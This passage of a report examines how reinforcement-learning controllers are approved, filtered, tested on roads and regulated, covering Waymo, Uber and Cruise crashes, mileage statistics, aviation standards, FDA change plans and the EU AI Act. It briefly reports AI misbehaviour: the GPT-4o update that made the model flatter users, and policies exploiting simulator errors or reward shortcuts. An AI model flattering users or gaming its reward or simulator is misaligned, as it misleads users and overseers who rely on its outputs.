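Jang and colleagues tested this procedure on two simulated plants. One was a digital copy of a paper mill, where paper weight had to stay within 2% of its target and moisture within 1.5%. The other was the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant with 52 measurements and 21 kinds of disturbance. The procedure reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. Of those it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method.

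Halving the number of wrong approvals is useful, but about one approval in 23 (4.4%) is still wrong. A "failure" here is a low combined score for broken limits, bad worst cases and slow recovery, so it isn't necessarily an accident. Even so, the operator of a real chemical plant should keep the old controller connected after approval. The mathematical guarantee is also looser than the test result, since it ensures only that at most 10% of the policies examined will be both unsafe and approved.

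That guarantee also assumes that the new policy is a typical member of the same group as the 500 policies used to set the margin. A company that trains thirty policies and submits the one with the best score breaks this assumption, and Jang and colleagues list selection bias among the things that would invalidate the guarantee. To keep the guarantee, the company would need to select the other 500 policies in the same way.

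### A cooling plant and a car at speed

Every guarantee described here depends on working sensors, a rule that covers the danger, and either a correct model or accurate predictions. The machine also needs a safe fallback for when something still goes wrong. The harm an error does varies greatly between machines.

| What goes wrong | Cooling plant | Car at 20 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | The water is warmer than predicted until the next decision, five minutes later | A wet road doubles the stopping distance from 25 metres to 50 |
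| A sensor is wrong | The water runs a degree or two too warm | The filter does not know that a pedestrian is there |
| A rule is missing | Occupants complain and staff add a limit | The gap may first come to light in a crash |
| The policy has to give up control | The old controller takes over | The car needs 2.5 seconds of hard braking to stop |

The sensor problem arose in practice with BCOOLER. At one point a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one, which measures the water supply. BCOOLER learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F, the upper limit, at the main thermometer. This was the right response if the main thermometer was accurate, but if that was the faulty one, the water was too warm and the filter could not detect it. Either way, the error was small, and staff could correct it by recalibrating a thermometer.

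An error of the same kind in a car can be fatal. On a wet road that halves the braking power, the car behind the lorry needs 50 metres to stop and has 35. The filter still uses the dry-road figure, so it calculates a margin of 10 metres when the true margin is minus 15. By then, braking cannot prevent a collision. Goodall and Belardinelli give a car that has passed its stopping distance as an example of a state from which a crash is certain.

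Engineers can build the filter for worse roads, but the car then has to drive more slowly. To stop within 35 metres on that wet road, it must stay below about 60 kilometres per hour. If the filter always assumes ice, with an eighth of the dry braking power, the limit is about 30. That would make the car very safe from this kind of crash, but few people would buy a car that always drove so slowly. A practical filter therefore has to estimate how slippery the road is, and that estimate can be wrong too.

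Filters protect even less against perception errors. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. If the vision system misclassifies a child as a shadow, a filter that relies on it will allow a path through the child. Any other check on a planned path, including Waymo's validation layer, can fail in the same way if it depends on the same mistaken detection. A second sensor of a different type helps, as long as it doesn't fail in the same conditions.

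The fallback needs testing as well. Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking or landing when a machine is outside the states its shield can protect. Stopping is nearly always safe for a slow delivery robot on a pavement, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a drone over a crowd has nowhere safe to land. Fast machines need an escape available at all times, which a predictive safety filter is designed to maintain, because there may be no safe action left once an emergency begins.

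Cars should still have safety filters, because a filter that works on most roads, with most pedestrians, will prevent many crashes that the policy would have caused. But a proof that a car is safe in its model doesn't establish its crash rate on real streets. That rate depends on how often the model, the sensors or the rules turn out to be wrong there, which developers can only learn by driving on them.

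## What driverless-car accidents show, and how much driving proves safety

Companies have been testing driverless cars on real streets for years and have learned partly from accidents. Uber's fatal crash in 2018, a Cruise car's dragging of a pedestrian in 2023 and Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 each revealed a specific fault. These cases provide very little evidence about RL, though, and a list of accidents isn't enough to measure how often a car fails, which takes millions of miles of driving.

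### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

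The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and kept switching between those two labels and bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

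The car still had time to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 50 metres away, based on the speeds the NTSB lists. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, which would have stopped the car in under 30 metres. But the software didn't predict that the pedestrian would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's rule for emergencies then made things worse. Because Uber worried about false alarms, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the danger. If it could no longer avoid the collision after that, it only slowed the car gently and sounded an alert, leaving any hard braking to the operator. Braking as hard as possible for the full 1.2 seconds would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 17, by a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to act. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency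 braking while Uber's software was driving. The operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before the crash.

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and criticised the decision to cut the crew from two people to one. The pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight also contributed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

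The findings don't mention reinforcement learning. People wrote the rules for the one-second delay and the gentle slowdown, so the crash is a better argument against badly designed backstops than against learned policies.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that the dragging probably injured her further.

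The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because it clears the road, but it is dangerous when somebody is under the wheels. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits to deploy cars and to test them without a human operator. Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

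The known fault was that the car made a wrong classification and then carried out a standard manoeuvre. This could happen in a car built with or without RL, and the explanation doesn't cover how Cruise trained the parts involved.

### Waymo and the construction zones, 2026

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on April 11 and five more on April 19 drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars, and had updated their software by June 29. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix a month later, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting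 to run on freeways again* (2026).

Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). That month another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) adds that Waymo must show its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return.

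The order covers testing as well as passenger service, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), so Waymo will have to gather much of its new evidence outside California's freeways. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo points out that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

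The recall filing describes the defect as failing to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The field for the cause is blank, and the filing doesn't mention RL. Wrong priorities could come from a badly weighted reward, as with the delivery robot that preferred its short route, or from engineers setting the priorities by hand.

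### What it would take to blame RL

A dirty sensor, an outdated map or a hand-written rule can cause a crash even in a car with RL-trained parts. To connect a crash to RL, investigators would need to know which component chose the action and how its developer trained it. They could then replay the scene with a version trained another way. If both versions made the same mistake, RL would probably not be the cause.

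The developer already has the logs and simulator needed for this, so a regulator could reasonably ask for it after a serious accident. Until someone does this analysis, attributing driverless-car crashes to RL is a guess.

### What a clean record can prove

An accident proves that a kind of failure is possible. To find out how common it is, suppose that a car has the same small chance r of causing a death in every mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

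(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

As with the Zurich robot's ten clean runs, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would still happen one time in twenty:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For the robot's ten runs it gives 30% instead of 26%, but over millions of miles the difference is negligible.

Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning in the RAND research institute's study *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safer than human drivers. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would need to drive n = 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way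 would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Proving a modest improvement is much harder. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles of driving to prove a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 44. Chance can easily move a count of 44 by six or seven in either direction, so over a much shorter distance nobody could tell the safer fleet from human drivers.

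Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure of 275 million. This doesn't prove that its cars are less deadly than human drivers, because RAND's figure requires that there be no deaths in those miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths because it considers its mileage too low to judge. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also a national average that includes freeways and country roads. The required mileage depends slightly on what is counted. Driverless Future, a commentator's site, counts fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and gets 291 million miles.

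### Earlier evidence from smaller crashes

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so it takes much less driving to detect a difference in injury rates. The table's figures come from applying the rule of three to the human crash rates Waymo uses for its cities, except the figure for deaths, which is Kalra and Paddock's national one.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate | Waymo's rate per million miles |
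|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | Not published separately |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 |

A real fleet will have some injuries within a few million miles, so it needs to drive more than the minimum distance to prove its safety. But a large difference in injury rates still shows up early.

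Injury rates are good evidence of fewer injuries but weaker evidence of fewer deaths, because this method assumes that deaths will fall roughly in line with injuries. That is reasonable for human drivers in different years or cities, who make similar mistakes, but a machine may make different ones. A car that never followed too closely but occasionally failed to recognise a person, as Uber's did, could have very few minor crashes and an unusually large share of fatal ones.

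### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Nearly all the comparisons concern Waymo, because few other companies publish their mileage. By Waymo's own figures, its cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. Luck can't explain the gap, because three crashes would be plausible for a fleet that averaged nine over this distance but not for one that averaged 58. Waymo's cars were also in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

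The latest of these comparisons to pass peer review is a 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, which covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, they found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo applies the same peer-reviewed method to newer data on its website, but reviewers haven't checked those results.

The result depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo starts with police records from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the roughly one in three injury crashes that people never report. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet's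 rate is counted the second way, so comparing it with a human rate counted the first way would make the fleet seem twice as dangerous as it is.

Teoh and colleagues independently checked Waymo's crash rate for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. Companies have to report even tiny scrapes to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, driverless Waymos had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The paper was a preprint in July 2026, and it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures.

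The IIHS study's results vary a good deal by city. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but human drivers would have only about two crashes in the 555,000 miles covered there, too few for a meaningful comparison. Waymo's own study reports a larger reduction in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes. The gap likely arises because the two studies measure different outcomes and use different human baselines. The IIHS study averages human driving over the whole urban area, while Waymo's gives extra weight to the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time and where people crash more often. Waymo's baseline seems fairer, but it requires additional modelling that favours the company.

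Another problem with the data, which Jang (2026) points out in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, is that many driverless cars are empty when they crash, so there is one fewer person to hurt. In Jang's sample, 28.1% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 65.6% of human drivers' crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 43.8%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is convincing about the rate of crashes, but it doesn't show how badly passengers get hurt in the crashes that remain.

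Jang also gives a reason to be careful with studies that rely on written crash descriptions, because the companies write those descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model reading the descriptions reached the same conclusion in only seven of these. The IIHS researchers may have read more sceptically than the model, but they worked from the same texts.

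The average human driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance data suggest that car age makes little difference to the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the latest cars. There is no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

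The case that Waymo injures fewer people per mile on city streets is strong, because police records, insurance claims and an outside group's reading of the crash reports all support it. The size of the benefit is less certain, and the result doesn't extend to companies that publish no mileage or to freeways, which Waymo's crash comparison leaves out. The sixteen construction-zone entries in the recall filing and on Route 101 would add little or nothing to a crash count anyway, because driving through a work site without a collision isn't a crash.

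### New software and old miles

The rule of three assumes that the same car drove all n miles and will drive the next ones, but Waymo's cars have changed many times. Waymo drove nearly all of its 271.3 million miles before it installed the recall software in the second half of June 2026.

Suppose the current software drove only the last 20 million miles (an invented figure). If nobody died in them, the rule gives an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. So short a record proves almost nothing about deaths, but it would still be useful for serious injuries, because human drivers would have caused about four such crashes over that distance. A company that drives millions of miles a week can therefore check each new version's serious-injury rate within weeks or months, but it may never be able to check any single version's death rate.

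Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions of its driving system, saying that dividing them would leave too few in each group. It also says that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown fast. Pooling is a fair way to measure the programme's record so far, but it is a less reliable guide to how next month's cars will perform, because one bad update may barely change an average over many good versions.

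How much to discount miles driven before a software change depends on the change. Editing a written rule about cones may alter a car's behaviour only near cones, but retraining a neural network, with RL or any other method, can alter its behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change. Waymo's fix also made the cars give construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards, and a change like that needs testing around those other hazards too.

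Cars running the same software can also fail together, so their miles are not independent. The thirteen entries in the recall filing happened on just three days, because cars met the same closure and made the same mistake. A fleet can build up a long clean record and then have seven failures in a day, so a developer should treat 3/n as an optimistic limit.

### How safe is safe enough

Proving safety takes a long time, but Kalra and Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study, that companies should be allowed to start early. They compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In their model, early release prevented more harm, a result Waymo cites in its own defence.

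About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save about 400 lives a year, so waiting ten years for better ones would mean about 4,000 more deaths. The early cars would also improve with experience.

It is hard to know whether the cars are 10% safer. RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement in deaths would take 5 billion miles of driving. By the same method, showing a 10% improvement would take about 22 billion miles, some 80 times Waymo's total. Before release, a company couldn't tell whether its car would save 400 lives a year or cause 400 more deaths. The argument also assumes that a bad early crash won't set the technology back, but the Uber and Cruise programmes both ended after such a crash.

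It works better for a small fleet. Cars twice as deadly as human drivers would cause about one extra death in every 90 million miles. If they also caused twice as many injuries, the problem would be obvious within about 3 million miles, and the company could stop. This favours a staged release, as long as the cars' worst failures would show up in injury figures.

People who want a stricter standard argue that pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose to take the risk of a driverless car. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, objects to such a standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected driverless cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills so many.

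Adkins has the stronger argument about city streets. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and they seem to be among those who benefit most from Waymo's cars. Keeping the cars off city streets until they were perfect would put bystanders at more risk.

But average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. A road worker behind a row of cones depends on drivers understanding what cones mean, and fewer crashes at intersections don't help that worker much if a few cars in the fleet drive through the cones. Unfamiliar failures are also harder for other people to guard against, because few would expect, for example, a car that had just hit someone to start moving again with the person underneath.

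This is a good reason for a stricter standard, but lowering the permitted death rate would be a poor way to set one. Requiring driverless cars to be ten times safer than people would raise the test driving needed from 275 million miles to 2.75 billion, which no company could complete before deployment. A more practical rule is to judge each kind of road separately, and to keep cars off any road where they repeat a dangerous mistake after their maker says it has fixed the problem.

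Under California's order, Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets, where its record is good, but not on freeways, where it has published no crash comparison and its cars kept entering work zones after two rounds of fixes. The ban has a drawback, because some of those passengers will now travel the same freeways with human drivers, who also drive into work zones. If Waymo or the state published how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each do this per million miles, we could tell whether the ban makes road workers safer.

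## What regulators and standards require before release

California barred Waymo from its freeways only after the company's cars had driven into work zones. Regulators also have to decide what a company must show before it releases a system, and their answers differ between aviation, road transport and medicine. By December 2026, aviation authorities had put off most decisions about RL. Road regulators mostly leave the training method to the company but expect it to argue that the whole car is safe. The US medical regulator can approve some future updates in advance.

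### Why aviation has put RL off

Aviation regulators check how engineers build software as well as how it performs, because flight tests alone can't establish the safety they want. A failure that could destroy a large aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years of nonstop flying by a thousand aircraft. Engineers instead write down everything the software must do and trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. The checks range from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety.

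This method doesn't work for a neural network, because training determines the network's numbers and no engineer can point to the ones that make an aircraft climb near a hill. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on the problem since 2019. According to its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition of its standard will cover only functions at level C or below, and only networks that are trained by supervised learning and stop learning before release, so RL has to wait for a second edition.

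The committee explains that these limits prevent learning during operation and guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. It treats a released network as ordinary software that either qualifies or doesn't, which makes no sense for a network that keeps changing. This is a good reason to exclude a policy that learns in flight, but not an RL policy that is frozen before release.

A better reason to treat frozen RL policies separately is that aviation has little experience of inspecting the simulators and rewards used to train them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed checks called *learning assurance*, meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network copes with data it has not seen before. For supervised learning, many of these checks concern the training data, including where they came from and how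 people labelled them. A policy that learned in a simulator has no labels, so an inspector would have to examine the simulator and the reward instead.

The cap at level C is easier to defend. The usual limit for a failure at that level is about one in 100,000 flight hours, and 300,000 hours without such a failure could support a claim that a system meets it. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would fly that many hours in a year, so airlines could find out fairly quickly whether the new checks work.

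The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives target dates of December 31, 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a separate report on what the standard would need in order to cover RL.

EASA has moved in a similar order. Its March 2024 concept paper defined RL but left it to a later update. The paper set the same level C cap for supervised learning and a stricter cap, level D, for unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA cited its limited experience from real operations and the lack of an accepted way to meet some of the hardest requirements.

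In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on AI. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves RL for a future extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It also excludes systems that learn during operation and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone-regulation site 120magl.

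EASA (2026) first included RL in its guidance in June 2026, in a draft third issue of the concept paper. The draft also considers operations with no human present. Comments closed on August 12. A concept paper is not binding, so a company with an RL flight controller has draft guidance but still no finished rule to comply with.

These limits apply to software that flies with the aircraft. EASA (2026) suggested in a paper for a September conference that a tool used on the ground may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. An RL program that arranges a circuit board could be acceptable now, as long as engineers verify every layout.

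A rule based on the training method is also easy to get around. An engineer could train a policy by RL in a simulator and then use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The first edition of the standard, read literally, might cover the copy, which would have most of the original's faults.

### What goes into a safety case

Road regulators start with the whole vehicle and increasingly ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, describes what such an argument should cover for a driverless vehicle. It calls for independent assessment but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require a particular training method.

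Suppose a company wants to run the Zurich delivery robot without a person ready to press stop. Its main claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe on the pavements of one district, in daylight and dry weather. It would then break this claim into smaller ones it can test.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What RL makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects people | Labelled images and street tests | Little, if supervised learning trained the detector |
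| It keeps away from them | Simulated and real encounters | There is no written rule to inspect, and each move changes what happens next |
| The simulator is accurate enough | Predicted results beside real ones | Training tends to exploit the simulator's errors |
| The reward doesn't favour dangerous shortcuts | The crash rate above which staying parked scores higher | Designers must justify the whole balance of rewards |
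| The robot stops safely when a part fails | Faults that engineers introduce on purpose | The policy may reach situations nobody tested |
| Updates don't make it worse | Repeated tests of every version | Retraining can change behaviour anywhere |

The company also has to explain why these claims together support the main one, which is the hardest step for a learned policy. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous move once in 1,000 hours, and a safety filter misses one dangerous move in 100. If these failures are independent, a dangerous move gets through once in 100,000 hours. But suppose half of the dangerous moves happen because the camera missed a person, and the filter relies on the same camera. The filter will miss all of those, so a dangerous move will get through about once in 2,000 hours.

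The safety case in this example would be wrong by a factor of 50 even if both pieces of evidence were accurate. Engineers can read the code of a hand-written controller to see which faults would affect both parts. But nobody can list the conditions in which a large neural network fails, so the company would have to test the policy and the filter together, with camera errors included.

To follow UL 4600, companies must also keep checking their claims after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. If a company claims that its cars stay out of closed lanes, every entry into a construction zone counts against the claim, even if no one is hurt. Waymo's entries into construction zones would have immediately disproved such a claim in a safety case.

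The main weakness of a safety case is that the company that writes it wants it to be accepted. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that a type with decades of service must be safe. A developer whose self-driving cars have covered millions of miles without an accident could easily make the same mistake. Assessors therefore need access to the company's data, and regulators must be willing to reject a weak case.

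### What carmakers have to show

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. The other is a technical regulation for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and those countries still have to write it into national law. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

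A manufacturer must test its driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on the cars after release, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It also needs an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and dealing with risks. The rules contain no single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which analyzes the draft, contrasts the safety-case approach with "a single, bright-line performance metric".

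Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, according to UN News (2026). This matters for RL because a policy may have learned to exploit errors in its training simulator. A company that trains with RL should therefore test the policy in a different simulator, or show that scores in the training simulator have matched results on the road.

The UN regulations on automated driving are new, and nobody knows yet how strictly countries will apply them. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and said they do not definitively validate the technology.

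Carmakers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024 on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Older standards cover parts that break and systems that are unsafe even when nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on errors in AI components, including how to argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. A broader standard on AI in safety functions, ISO 22440, was still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026).

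California legally requires self-driving cars to be released in stages, through permits. Under a system that dates from 2018, its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use, while another state agency authorises paid rides. A company applying for public use specifies the roads and conditions its cars can handle and certifies that its own tests have convinced it they are safe. This requires less argument than a full safety case, but the state can withdraw a permit or narrow it to certain roads, as it did with Cruise and Waymo.

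### Approving a medical update in advance

A company that significantly changes a medical device in the United States usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This is slow if the company wants to retrain the device's software every few months. In 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If a later update follows the plan, the company can release it without a new application.

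In guidance finalised for AI in December 2024, the FDA asks companies to describe the changes they plan to make, provide a protocol for developing and testing each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that recommends vasopressor doses for adults with sepsis. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on new records of similar patients, if each version does at least as well as the last on a specified test. Extending the software to children would probably require a new application, because the plan covers only adults.

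The guidance allows for automatic updates, so a plan could in principle cover an RL policy that keeps learning. But the company has to specify the changes closely enough to test them. A policy that retrains every month and goes into use only after passing a fixed test could meet this requirement. One that adjusts itself after every patient would not, unless the company could show that every possible version would be safe. Restricting the policy to a narrow range of doses that doctors already use might make this possible, but would also limit what it could learn.

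Even monthly retraining needs a reliable test, which is harder to get for RL than for most medical AI. The maker of a program that reads X-rays can try each new version on the same labelled images. The maker of a dosing policy would need off-policy evaluation, which in sepsis research gave a top score to a policy of treating nobody. If a plan relied on such an estimate, a dangerous update could pass.

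Small losses can also add up. If each version may be up to 1 percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could leave the device 10 points less accurate, even though each one passed. A good plan would compare each new version with both the original and the previous one.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to manage risks throughout each system's life, check their data, keep records, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. The Act doesn't single out RL, but it has two provisions about systems that keep learning after sale.

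One concerns *feedback loops*, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. For example, a dosing policy that rarely gives a drug to older patients will collect little evidence that the drug would help them. Developers must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later learning. The other provision resembles the FDA's plans. A substantial change normally requires a new assessment, but changes the developer specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

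Human oversight is harder to arrange for very fast systems, such as the Lausanne tokamak's controller. EASA accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Its latest draft guidance suggests that an independent system could do some of the monitoring, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). This could work if the monitoring system is independent, but that requirement raises the same problem as the shared camera.

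The Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. As passed, it set August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, a hospital that buys an AI medical device in December 2026 can't assume that the device's maker has had to meet the high-risk duties. For aircraft and cars, the Act's requirements apply through the laws for those sectors, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal partly for this purpose.

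### Keeping a record of the reward

A company can describe a finished car in detail without explaining what it rewarded during training. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document to fill this gap. In it, developers record what the system should optimise, why they chose that goal, who has an interest in the results, how they built and tested the system, and what would make them change it. They revise the report whenever the system changes and keep a log of the revisions.

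A reward report could have helped with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Before release, the report would have had to describe the new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, what OpenAI expected it to improve, and what might go wrong. Whoever listed those risks might have asked for a flattery test. The report would also have helped investigators afterwards.

A reward report can't prevent harm if nobody acts on it, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their rewards private. Regulators could require developers to submit one confidentially as part of a safety case or a change control plan. This would take little extra work, because engineers already have to make the choices the report describes.

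### The algorithm or the whole system

The sectors differ most in whether they treat RL as a separate category.

| Rules | Is RL singled out? | Learning during use | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation standard and EASA's rule proposal | Yes, left for later | Excluded | How it built the learned part, and that the whole system is safe |
| UL 4600 and the UN driving rules | Not in their main requirements | The company has to justify changes | That the whole vehicle is safe, before and after release |
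| FDA change control plans | No | Possible within an approved plan | That the device works, and that it can test each planned change |
| EU AI Act | No | Allowed, with duties about feedback loops | Risk management, records, oversight and performance |

None of these rules requires a mathematical proof that the learning algorithm is safe. According to mefby, even EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and it aims to limit and manage the uncertainty instead. Model-free RL's lack of intrinsic guarantees is therefore not a legal obstacle in itself, but the company has to find other evidence that its system is safe.

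Judging the whole system is the better approach for most uses, because a policy that chooses bids shouldn't need the same approval as one that steers a lorry. But regulators still need to know how a company trained its policy to decide which test scores to trust.

### Whether the rules keep out useful systems

Developers object that such rules could delay systems that would save lives. In aviation, stakeholders are asking whether compliance costs will slow development, according to Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety*. This would affect small companies most, since they need specialists to write a safety case or a change control plan however few products they sell.

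Common rules save carmakers money because they can use one safety case in many countries instead of preparing a different one for each. UN officials gave this as a reason for the new driving rules. EASA has proposed that if a system clearly makes flying safer overall, its developer could qualify for checks one level less strict, except where a failure could be catastrophic. The EASA draft also lets developers gather evidence by running a system in shadow mode.

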